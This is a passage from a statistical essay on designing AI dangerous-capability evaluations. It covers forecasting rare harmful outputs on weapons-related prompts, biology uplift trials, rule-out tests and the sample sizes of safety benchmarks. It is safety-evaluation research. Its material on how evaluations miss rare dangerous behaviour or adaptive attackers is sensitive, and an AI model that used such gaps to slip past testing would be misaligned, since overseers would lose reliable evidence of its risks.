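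Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates, which are the worse error for safety purposes, occurred in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

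Jones and colleagues don't calculate power, because they aren't testing a hypothesis. When they forecast how often prompts would exceed a high elicitation probability, the typical error was a factor of about 7 with 100 prompts and about 6 with 1,000. The improvement may have been small because they still fitted the line to ten points. They assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the evaluators, but attackers who adapt to the model will not.

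The forecast has no critical count, so the sawtooth can't arise in the usual way. But evaluators still rely on whole-number counts if they have to estimate elicitation probabilities by sampling. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the model. To cover other wordings, they sampled 100 answers to each prompt and counted those containing a key word. A prompt with a low elicitation probability may produce no such answer in 100 attempts, so they increased the number of samples to 500 when fewer than ten prompts had produced one.

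Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, reduce this problem with importance sampling. They make the rare output more common, then weight each occurrence by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the altered process makes an output 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth of an event. Because the total can be fractional, an extremely rare output no longer has to be counted as zero. They demonstrated the method on a small model that writes children's stories, looking for unusually hard-to-read text, and describe the computation as demanding even for that model.

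The 2024 model of detection rates by Bova and colleagues concerns a series of tests over time. It places danger on a single scale, where $y^*$ is the threshold that developers care about and $y_t$ is the current system's true level. A function $r(y)$ describes how sensitive the available tests are to danger at level $y$. The probability that all the tests miss a system beyond the threshold is

$$P(\text{miss}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(y)\,dy\right).$$

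In one of their illustrations, the threshold is 5 and systems eventually reach level 10. Constant testing at a sensitivity of 0.5 leaves an 8% chance of never noticing that a system has crossed the threshold. If the sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests, the chance rises to about 40%. The model therefore accounts for whether there are enough tests just beyond the threshold, which a power calculation for one evaluation leaves out.

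Bova and colleagues' model doesn't specify how many prompts or participants give a particular sensitivity. They suggest treating sensitivity as proportional to the resources spent, but in the running example, adding the 819th prompt lowers the exact power. In their terms, the evaluation's total sensitivity (the integral in the formula) drops from 1.49 to 0.88. The false-alarm rate also falls, but their model can't represent this because it assumes that tests never give false positives and so has no significance level.

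### Which evaluations could show a sawtooth?

Adding one run to an agent evaluation can reduce its power a lot. Suppose an older model succeeds in 5% of its runs and evaluators want to detect a new model that succeeds in 40%. With seven runs, two successes are significant at the 5% level, and power is 84%. With eight runs, significance requires three successes, and power falls to 68%. With ten runs, the number in the AI Security Institute's test, power is 83%, still slightly lower than with seven runs.

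A cut-off on a percentage can have the same effect without any significance test. Gupta and colleagues ask whether experts rate at least 10% of model-assisted work as expert-level. If each plan counts as one unit, the 90 chemical plans need nine such ratings to pass and the 91 nuclear plans need ten. With a true share of 15%, the chance of passing is 94% for 90 plans and 89% for 91. The observed shares ranged from 19% to 69%, so the extra required rating did not affect their result.

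The table orders these cases by the number of events expected if the capability is present. The benchmark row assumes that the model answers half the questions correctly and that its result is compared with a fixed score.

| Evaluation | Expected events | Power lost at a step |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 969 questions | about 485 | about 2 points |
| Share of 90 plans rated expert-level | about 14 | 4 points |
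| Two models, 2,309 prompts each | about 12 and 2 | almost none, because both counts vary |
| Rare dangerous answers, 818 prompts, fixed baseline | about 4 | 19 points |
| Agent, seven runs, fixed baseline | about 3 | 16 points |
| Average scores or directly calculated probabilities | no event count | little or none |

Miller's recommended 1,000 questions belong in the first row when the outcome is a correct answer. If a team sends 1,000 prompts to look for a dangerous answer that appears 0.5% of the time, it can expect five such answers, so the evaluation belongs with the 818 prompts.

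## Does a lower baseline rate really make a capability harder to detect?

Suppose a team improves its grader, so that the baseline rate falls from 0.08% to 0.036%, while the capability still adds four events per 1,000 prompts. With 1,000 prompts, power falls from 86% to 81%. This drop is another artefact of whole-number counts, because fewer false alarms can't make the capability harder to detect. But depending on what stays fixed as the baseline falls, a low baseline can also reduce power in a way that no choice of test can fix.

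### What stays fixed?

The table shows the power of a test with 1,000 prompts if the dangerous rate is always 0.4 percentage points above the baseline, 0.5%, or five times the baseline. All three assumptions match the running example when the baseline is 0.1%. The counts are Poisson.

| Baseline rate | Critical count | Power: baseline plus 0.4 points | Power: always 0.5% | Power: five times baseline |
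|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 4 | 73.5% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| 0.08% | 3 | 85.7% | 87.5% | 76.2% |
| 0.05% | 3 | 82.6% | 87.5% | 45.6% |
| 0.036% | 3 | 81.0% | 87.5% | 26.9% |
| 0.035% | 2 | 93.1% | 96.0% | 52.2% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 91.5% | 96.0% | 9.0% |

Physicists assume a fixed increment when they hold the signal $s$ constant and vary the background $b$. The same assumption describes a better grader, which catches the same dangerous responses but raises fewer false alarms. As the baseline rate falls from 0.08% to 0.036%, the critical count stays at three. Some evaluations of a dangerous model reach three events only because one of them is a false alarm, and this happens less often with the better grader.

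The test has also become much stricter, with its actual false-alarm probability falling from 4.7% to 0.6%. At a slightly lower baseline of 0.035%, the critical count drops to two and power rises to 93%. A randomized test, which uses the full 5% false-alarm probability at every baseline, has 86% power at a baseline of 0.08% and 93% at 0.036%. The better grader therefore makes detection easier when the strictness of the test is held constant.

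If the dangerous rate is fixed at 0.5%, lowering the baseline never reduces power. A critical count that was high enough for the old baseline is still high enough for a lower one, so the team can keep it and have the same power. If the baseline is low enough, the team can reduce the critical count, which raises power. This case applies when a developer defines the dangerous rate in absolute terms, such as completing a simulated attack in 40% of runs, no matter how badly the older model did.

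If the dangerous model's rate is a fixed multiple of the baseline, a lower baseline does reduce power. At a baseline of 0.01%, five times the baseline is only 0.05%, so 1,000 prompts produce half an event on average and 61% of evaluations of the dangerous model record no events. The randomized test's power falls from 81% at a baseline of 0.1% to 24% at 0.01%. The last column rises twice, from 73.5% to 76.2% and from 27% to 52%, because the critical count drops by one each time, causing jumps that the randomized test doesn't have.

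No other test could recover this loss. With Poisson counts, cutting both rates to a tenth is equivalent to running the original evaluation and deleting each event with 90% probability, and random deletion can't add information. With a fixed increment, lowering the baseline can't lose information, because the team could turn the better grader's results into the old grader's by adding random false alarms.

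If the dangerous model's rate is a fixed multiple of the baseline, a team can make up for a lower baseline only with a larger sample. To detect a doubling of the baseline with 80% power, the team needs about 9 expected events from the baseline and 18 from the dangerous model. That takes about 9,100 prompts at a baseline of 0.1% and 91,000 at 0.01%.

### A trial with nine successes

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much this matters when people are the sample. The novices worked for 39 four-hour sessions without protocols or instruction. The primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three tasks in the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

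To choose the sample size, the team assumed success rates for each task. For people with only the internet, these were 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for DNA assembly and 42% for virus production. Allowing for some correlation between tasks, the team assumed that 18.8% of this group would complete the whole sequence, compared with 40.4% of people who also had language models.

At those rates, the groups would have had about 14 and 31 successes. In fact, 5 of 76 people succeeded with the internet alone and 4 of 77 with models. Cell culture went about as assumed, with 55% of the internet group succeeding. But only 18% of that group managed the DNA assembly and 12% the virus production, each less than a third of the assumed rate. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at another, about one person in the group would have completed all three. Five did, partly because people who succeeded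 at one task tended to succeed at others, and partly because participants had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production.

How badly the low baseline hurt the trial depends on which part of the original assumption we keep. The next table uses the formula that gives 75 people per group for the planned rates, but replaces the planned baseline with the 6.6% that Hong and colleagues observed.

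| What stays as planned | Success with models | People needed per group for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with models, 40.4% | 40.4% | 25 |
| Increase of 21.6 percentage points | 28.2% | 51 |
| Odds ratio of 2.9 | 17.1% | 160 |
| Ratio of success rates, 2.1 | 14.1% | 277 |

The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the odds ratio compares the odds in the two groups. When success is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the success rates. The first two figures are somewhat too low, because the formula relies on a normal approximation and the internet group would have only two or three successes. Even so, with the same lower-than-expected baseline, the trial is either larger than necessary or about a quarter of the necessary size.

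Hong and colleagues judged their trial by odds ratios and called it underpowered. At the observed baseline, they estimated its power at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. These figures look too high for the test they used, Fisher's test. An exact calculation for that test, with groups of 76 and 77 people, gives just under 25% for an odds ratio of 2 and just under 60% for an odds ratio of 3.

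They had preregistered a two-proportion z-test, which assumes that the numbers of successes are large enough for a normal approximation. When few participants succeeded, they switched to Fisher's exact test, registering the change before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group. The switch was right, but it made significance harder to reach, because success counts are whole numbers, which keeps the actual false-alarm rate of Fisher's test well below the permitted 5%.

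The trial had too few successes to compare, and correcting for this strictness wouldn't have made its result significant. With five successes in the internet group, Fisher's test required 13 in the group with models. The mid p-value, which includes only half the probability of the observed result, would have reduced that to 12, but the group had four. The trial's sample size also wasn't just past a drop in the power sawtooth, since power rises almost smoothly when both groups' counts vary.

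The plan could have been less optimistic. Before the results were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) predicted 12% success with the internet and 27% with models. These forecasts were still too high, but they were closer to the results than the team's. At the predicted rates, the normal formula gives a trial of this size about 76% power.

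### What partial progress recovered

Hong and colleagues found more evidence of an effect on outcomes that more people reached. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days earlier on average. For a doubling of the odds of success, the normal formula gives 66% power at this baseline but only about a third at the baseline of the core sequence. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (p = 0.025), but this is weaker evidence because having a model might have affected who kept attending.

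They also divided four of the tasks into steps, such as requesting materials, requesting the correct ones, and growing a first batch of healthy cells. On 21 of the 22 steps, more people in the group with models succeeded than in the group without. This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones, and a small early lead could show up repeatedly.

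A better summary is the ordinal regression, which uses only the furthest step each person reached. Unlike a pass-or-fail outcome, this measure can distinguish someone who never ordered materials from someone who failed at the last step. For each task, the regression estimates how much having a model raised the odds of getting further. The probability that the effect was positive ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks.

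For the pooled analysis, Hong and colleagues instead fitted a Bayesian model to success or failure in all five tasks at once, including a preliminary pipetting test and a final measurement task. The model is hierarchical, so it treats the effects in different tasks as related but not identical. Results from the other tasks can therefore improve the estimate for a task with few successes. The model also accounts for differences in skill between participants.

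For the core sequence, the raw ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The model's estimate was 1.32, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart) from 0.69 to 2.35. The second interval is about half as wide on a logarithmic scale, which would normally take about four times as many people. For a typical task of this kind not included in the trial, the model gave a ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

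The extra precision depends on assuming that help with pipetting or cell culture predicts help with the whole sequence. The team also chose the statistical model after seeing how few people had succeeded. I would trust the pooled result as an estimate of modest average help, but not as a substitute for observing whether people can complete the sequence, because an AI model could help with most steps and still fail to help with the one where people get stuck.

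That may be part of what happened. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the participants' conversations with the models, found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so the participants' lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. The study also reports that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore have a similar baseline and a much higher success rate in the group with access to them.

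### A similar baseline with a large effect

A study with a 5% baseline isn't always underpowered. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without language models from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial. They report that, overall, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

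The 4.16 is best read as an odds ratio. Zhang and colleagues describe its interval as one for an odds ratio, and their adjusted accuracy rises from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5 rather than 4.16. The difference between an odds ratio and a ratio of accuracies is small at a 5% baseline but larger at a higher one. If half of the unaided answers had been correct, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean 81% accuracy with a model, 1.6 times the unaided rate.

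Results for individual tests show how strongly a ratio depends on the baseline:

| Test | Mean score, internet only | Mean score, with models | Ratio | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | +22.6 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | +30.9 |
| DNA-fragment coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | +61.1 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 |

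The virology test has the highest ratio but the smallest of the three gains in points. Its baseline is low partly because an answer counts as correct only if it identifies every true statement in a list. The baseline in the Long-Form Virology test was so high that even a perfect score with models would have given a ratio of only 1.7. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models made no difference there because everyone received the key research paper.

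The internet-only score on the virology test was 5.1%, slightly below the 6.6% baseline in the laboratory trial. If the virology test's scores of 5.1% and 28% were success rates in a trial with 76 and 77 people, the normal formula would give about 99% power. The laboratory trial lacked a large effect. Its low baseline made a modest effect hard to detect, but would not have prevented the trial from detecting an increase to 28%.

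The statistical comparison with the laboratory trial has limits. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 people with programming experience did the longer coding tasks. Each of the ten answered many questions, so the study produced far more outcomes than participants. But it reveals little about how much novices differ from each other, and the interval for the 4.16 can't remove that limitation.

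### Is it better if nobody succeeds without the model?

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had the opposite problem, a baseline that was too high. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the o1 group completed the work. After a second attempt, the totals were three and four.

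Once three of the five people in the internet group had succeeded, no result in the other group could have been significant. Even five successes out of five would have given a one-sided p-value of 0.22 by Fisher's test. If nobody in the internet group had succeeded, four successes in the other group would have been enough, with a p-value of 0.024. The baseline was high partly because the researchers had experts help participants who got stuck.

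Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that a good task is one that very few people, or none, can complete without AI, a property they call high resolution. This advice is sound if a dangerous model would raise success to some fixed level, such as 80%, but poor if the model only multiplies people's chances. If 1% of people can do a task unaided and 5% can do it with a model, detecting the difference with 90% power would take about 310 people per group. At the laboratory trial's baseline of 6.6%, detecting the same fivefold uplift would take only about 38 per group.

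According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters who considered a future repeat of the laboratory trial associated a fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. But with a fivefold uplift, 5% of novices succeed if the baseline is 1%, and 33% succeed if it is 6.6%. Anyone who sets a threshold as a ratio therefore needs to state the baseline too.

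Two of the pilot's other recommendations help with either kind of effect. Researchers can make a task harder by limiting time or materials, and they can divide it into segments that people attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that every participant provides an outcome for each segment. With Hong and colleagues' steps, by contrast, someone who failed an early one usually didn't reach the later ones.

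I'm less persuaded by the claim that uplift studies should give up on statistical power and concentrate on description. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that these studies don't currently decide whether a model is released. But Amazon added safeguards to a model after the trial by Gupta and colleagues, so some studies do lead directly to decisions. Romero-Severson and colleagues' rule of thumb for sample size is also weak. For a threat actor with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest giving the model to at least 100 people, to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. At that rate, a group of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing no successes.

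### Measuring the baseline first

Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots to estimate the baseline, or more time for participants to finish. A pilot with ten people would be too small to reliably distinguish a true success rate of 6.6% from the assumed 18.8%. It would have an even chance of recording no successes at the lower rate, but would also record none about one time in eight at the higher rate, so ten failures would be only weak evidence that the assumed rate was too high. Telling the two rates apart with 80% power would take about 50 people, two-thirds as many as the whole internet group in the main trial.

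METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, and a team of four spent over a year on it. METR says staffing is a bigger obstacle than money and recommends starting pilots of new study designs now, particularly for experts, who are harder to recruit than novices. It also proposes running trials about twice a year, on a schedule separate from model releases, and asking forecasters to register predictions in advance.

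METR counts the baseline among the trial's main results because people had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided. The next team can plan from 5 successes in 76 (6.6%) instead of from guesses. But the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 3% to 14%, and a sample size based on a ratio would change greatly over that range. METR describes a possible future finding as a rise of 15 percentage points. Detecting that rise from a 6.6% baseline with 90% power would take about 91 people per group by the normal-approximation formula.

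A measured baseline also goes out of date. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies (median 110 participants per study). The researchers said that control groups' ordinary tools increasingly contain AI, and that some participants secretly use a banned model. Either can raise the control group's success rate and make the uplift look smaller. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI to help them study, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

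Some interviewees suggested using AI agents as stand-in participants to find badly designed tasks before a pilot with people. This could save money, but it can't supply the missing baseline, because an agent's success rate doesn't indicate how often a novice will contaminate a dish of cells. Others recommended measuring progress on parts of a task, as Hong and colleagues did, and agreeing on standard comparison groups across studies.

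Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control group within one study from the baseline used to compare studies over time. One interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point moves so gradually that nobody notices a large total change. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone, and each new model doubles the previous success rate. After three models, 40% succeed, but each trial that uses the previous model as its baseline shows only a doubling. A third trial that also kept an internet-only group would show an eightfold rise.

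## What happens when the evaluation is meant to rule a capability out?

In a rule-out evaluation, low counts are the statistically significant ones. In the running example, a model whose only events are grader errors, at a rate of 0.1%, has a 74% chance of producing zero or one events in 1,000 prompts, which is few enough to rule out the dangerous rate of 0.5%.

Jumps between whole-number counts cause the most trouble in tests meant to rule a capability out, because counts of 0, 1 or 2 decide the result. The same happens in physicists' exclusion forecasts, where Bhattiprolu and colleagues call the median's sawtooth "particularly prominent and problematic" when there are few events.

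### The rule of three

Suppose that $n$ independent prompts produce no events. At a true rate $r$, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-r)^n$. The test rejects every rate for which this is below 5%, so the upper bound on the rate is the solution of

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation uses $\ln(1-r)\approx -r$, which is accurate for small rates. Statisticians call it the rule of three. A clean run of 1,000 prompts bounds the rate at about 0.3% with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications, as long as they had more than 30 patients. With 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%. With ten runs of an AI agent, the rule gives 30%,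 while the exact bound is 26%, as given earlier for Claude Opus 4.6.

The rule is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, which works for any count. After $k$ events, the one-sided upper bound is the rate at which a count of $k$ or fewer would have a probability of exactly 5%:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}r^j(1-r)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

For large $n$, the bound is about $3.00/n$ with no events, $4.74/n$ with one and $6.30/n$ with two. The first event raises the bound by 58%. The bound and the exact test are the same calculation, so a team can rule out a threshold rate whenever the upper bound is no higher than the threshold.

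Evaluators already use Clopper-Pearson intervals. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), a study of out-of-bounds behaviour, reports them for its single-condition rates. But a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end after a run with no successes is about $3.7/n$. For 1,000 prompts that is 0.37%, too high to rule out a rate of 0.3%.

If 1,000 prompts produced no events, three is an upper bound on the average number of events per 1,000 prompts, but the actual number in the next 1,000 can be higher. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, put the confidence that the next 1,000 will produce at most three events between 87.5% and 93.75%, and suggest a limit of four instead.

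### Planning for a clean run

Suppose a developer has to show that the rate of dangerous responses is below 0.3%, and the model's true rate is 0.05%. The evaluation needs at least 998 prompts for a run with no dangerous responses to be statistically significant. With 998 prompts, the model has only a 61% chance of such a run, so about two in five evaluations of this acceptable model would fail.

The obvious remedy is to send more prompts, but at first this makes failure more likely. The table gives exact binomial results.

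| Prompts | Most events allowed | Chance of ruling out 0.3% | Median expected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 998 | 0 | 60.7% | 0.050 |
| 1,385 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.016 |
| 1,386 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.080 |
| 1,579 | 0 | 45.4% | 0.0501 |
| 1,580 | 1 | 81.2% | 0.0499 |
| 2,096 | 1 | 71.8% | 0.013 |
| 2,097 | 2 | 91.1% | 0.013 |

From 998 to 1,579 prompts, a single event fails the model, so each added prompt lowers power by adding another chance of failure. At 1,580 prompts, the test tolerates one event and power jumps by 36 percentage points, nearly twice the 19-point step in the detection example. Power then falls again until the test tolerates two events. A developer who sends 2,000 prompts for a comfortable margin has a 74% chance of success, lower than with 1,580.

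As in detection, power falls because the test becomes stricter. A model whose rate is exactly 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing with 998 prompts and a 0.9% chance with 1,579. The larger test protects the public better, but it also fails more models that are acceptable.

Unlike in a detection evaluation, the median expected p-value falls as prompts are added while the median count stays the same. Each extra prompt raises the number of events expected at a rate of 0.3%, so any given count becomes stronger evidence against that rate. The median p-value therefore falls until the 1,386th prompt, when the median count rises from zero to one and the p-value becomes five times as large. Between that point and 1,579 prompts, the median p-value is above 0.05, so power is below 50%.

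A team that records one event in 998 prompts might want to continue to 1,580, where one event is acceptable. If it would have stopped after seeing no events in 998, continuing gives a dangerous model two chances to pass. A model with an event rate of exactly 0.3% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The team has to choose between the two plans before it sees the results, or use a test designed for repeated looks at the data.

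### A noisier grader with a better forecast

More oddly, a grader that raises more false alarms lowers the exclusion p-value of a run with no flagged responses. Suppose a team sends 1,000 prompts to a model that never gives a dangerous response, and wants to rule out a true rate of 0.3%. At that rate, the team would expect three dangerous responses plus $b$ false alarms from the grader. The exclusion p-value of a run with no flags is therefore $e^{-(3+b)}$, which falls as $b$ rises.

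| Expected false alarms | Median count | Median expected p-value | Chance of ruling out 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 100% |
| 0.69 | 0 | 0.025 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.116 | 50% |
| 1.67 | 1 | 0.053 | 19% |
| 1.74 | 2 | 0.148 | 18% |
| 1.75 | 2 | 0.147 | 48% |

Judged by the median p-value, a grader with 0.69 expected false alarms appears to give evidence twice as strong as a perfect grader, yet it halves the chance of success. A tiny increase in its error rate then makes the median p-value more than four times as large. Power has the same fault to a lesser degree. It rises from 18% to 48% when the expected number of false alarms passes about 1.74, because one event is then tolerable. But it never returns to the 100% that a perfect grader gives, so unlike the median p-value, it doesn't rank a noisier grader above a perfect one.

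A clean run with a noisy grader is surprising partly because the grader happened to raise no false alarms. That luck lowers the p-value and so counts as evidence against the dangerous rate. Bhattiprolu and colleagues (2022) point out that the exclusion p-value depends only on the sum of signal and background. If the grader raises three false alarms on average, a clean run would even "rule out" a dangerous rate of zero.

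Physicists have argued for decades about how to set upper limits when an experiment records few or no events. In *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, Feldman and Cousins (1998) proposed a method that avoids impossible results such as negative rates. For the same number of recorded events, however, it still gives a tighter upper limit when the expected background is higher. They ask why an experiment should "claim credit for expected backgrounds" when it recorded none. *Open statistical issues in particle physics* (2008) describes a bright student who removes an expected background of three events. If the experiment then records nothing, its 90% upper limit is 2.44 signal events. If it had recorded nothing without removing the background, the limit would have been 1.08.

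The student's work was still worthwhile, because an experiment with an expected background of three has only a 5% chance of recording nothing and so would rarely obtain the limit of 1.08. Feldman and Cousins suggest that when a count falls below the expected background, physicists should report the limit together with the average limit that repeated experiments would give without a signal. In their example, an experiment with a background of 3.5 records two events. Its limit is 2.7 signal events, but the average limit is 4.6, so readers can tell that the experiment was lucky.

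A common alternative is the $\text{CL}_s$ method, which divides the exclusion p-value by the probability of so low a count from background alone:

$$\text{CL}_s = \frac{P(K\le n \mid s+b)}{P(K\le n \mid b)}.$$

For a run with no flagged responses, this ratio is $e^{-(s+b)}/e^{-b} = e^{-s}$, whatever the expected number of false alarms $b$. With $s=3$, it is 0.050 for both the perfect grader and the one with 0.69 expected false alarms. The rule of three therefore applies directly to the expected number of dangerous responses, and the absence of false alarms does not tighten the limit.

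In an example from Bhattiprolu and colleagues, an experiment with an expected background of 8.4 events and an expected signal of 2.2 records five events. The p-value is 0.0475, which would exclude the signal, but $\text{CL}_s$ is 0.30, which would not. *Open statistical issues in particle physics* notes that statisticians may find $\text{CL}_s$ hard to justify formally because it is a ratio of two p-values. But for a single count, it equals the Bayesian probability that the signal is at least $s$, if all signal strengths were equally plausible beforehand.

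The median $\text{CL}_s$ still has a sawtooth. It jumps from 0.050 to 0.138 when the expected number of false alarms passes 0.693, then falls to 0.106 at 1.67. But it can never be lower than $e^{-s}$, so grader error can't make the forecast better than a perfect grader's. The exact Asimov p-value also moves in the right direction here, rising from 0.050 with a perfect grader to 0.080 with 0.69 expected false alarms.

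In a rule-out test, using a high estimate of the grader's false-alarm rate is less cautious, because it makes a positive result look more likely to be a false alarm. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe the same mistake in medicine. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder after the test had given about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound on the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using their best estimate of the rate.

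Suppose evaluators check a grader on 4,300 harmless responses and find no false alarms. The upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 0.07%, or 0.7 false alarms in 1,000 prompts. In the ordinary exclusion test, a clean run has a p-value of 0.025 if they use that bound and 0.050, the more cautious figure, if they assume no false alarms.

Missed dangerous responses matter more than false alarms when ruling out a capability, because they make a clean run more likely. If the grader catches only 80% of dangerous responses, a true rate of 0.3% becomes a detected rate of 0.24%. The team would then need a clean run of about 1,250 prompts instead of 998.

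### What a clean run is worth as evidence

A p-value doesn't give the probability that a model is safe. Kaur therefore measures a clean run by its likelihood ratio, which compares its probability at an elevated rate $r_1$ with its probability at an acceptable rate $r_0$:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-r_1}{1-r_0}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-n(r_1-r_0)}.$$

After a clean run, the odds that the rate is elevated equal the earlier odds multiplied by $\Lambda$. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one. For AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, $\Lambda$ is then 0.07 if the elevated rate is 1%, so a clean run cuts the odds by a factor of about 14. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, $\Lambda$ is 0.77 and the odds barely change.

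The table shows how many prompts a clean run needs to meet each standard, by elevated rate. The figures follow correctly from Kaur's formulas.

| Standard | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of an elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Under 5% chance of a clean run at the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
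| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The 5% standard is the rule of three. The other standards depend on how much evidence a decision requires. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, a clean run has to cut those odds by a factor of 100 to justify release.

These figures leave out the chance that an acceptable model will produce a clean run. That chance is about $e^{-nr_0}$, which equals $\Lambda = e^{-n(r_1-r_0)}$ when $r_0$ is half of $r_1$. A clean run that cuts the odds tenfold therefore occurs in only about 10% of evaluations of an acceptable model, and one that cuts them a hundredfold occurs in about 1%. A developer who sends 458 prompts to a model with a true rate of 0.5% should expect two or three events.

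Such a result is still some evidence against an elevated rate, because each event only about doubles the odds of one. Two events in 458 prompts cut those odds by a factor of 2.5. To have an 80% chance of a tenfold cut, the developer would need about 2,700 prompts, nearly six times the figure in the table. With that many prompts, the odds would still fall tenfold if as many as 16 events occurred.

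The earlier plan with 998 prompts does much better because its acceptable rate is one-sixth of the threshold. A clean run has a 61% chance if the true rate is 0.05% and a 5% chance if it is 0.3%, so it cuts the odds of the higher rate against the lower by a factor of 12. A planner needs both this factor, which measures the strength of the evidence, and the 61% chance of obtaining that evidence if the true rate is acceptable.

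Leaving out the second number also makes existing benchmarks look better than they are. Kaur calculates the power of eight evaluation suites to detect that a new model has halved a 1% rate of harm. Power ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. HarmBench, with 400, has 18.7% and AdvBench 22.6%. For 80% power, each model would need to answer about 3,679 prompts. These percentages reflect the sample sizes more than the benchmarks themselves, since XSTest's prompts test for excessive refusals and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

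The smallest of these power figures, 14.9%, is also too high for an exact test. It comes from a normal-approximation test that counts three events against none, out of 250 prompts each, as significant. Fisher's exact test gives that result a p-value of 0.12, and its power is only about 4%.

Kaur argues that a suite too small to compare two models can still be large enough to certify that one model is below a threshold, and counts several suites as adequate for a threshold of 1%. A clean run on those suites would rule out a rate of 1%, but a model below the threshold may be unlikely to produce one. On AdvBench, a model with a true rate of 0.5% has a 7% chance of a clean run and a 27% chance of at most one event, which is enough to rule out 1%. That is hardly better than the 22.6% power of the two-model comparison. If the true rate were 0.05%, the chance of ruling out 1% would be 97%, so AdvBench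 is adequate for certifying models far below the threshold.

Kaur says that a clean run can also be stronger evidence than a single harmful response, and gives an elevated rate of 1% as an example. But at that rate, 520 prompts would produce about five harmful responses, so a single one is also evidence of safety. For a single harmful response to be evidence of danger, but weaker than a clean run's evidence of safety, the elevated rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

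How much a clean run should change someone's belief depends on what they believed before. Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent for medical imaging that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, where the old agent caused them in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. If doctors already expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%, the same result lowers that figure to 0.11%. Evaluators could start from an older model's rate in the same way, but a new model may have gained the capability they are trying to rule out.

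### Is any rate too low to rule out?

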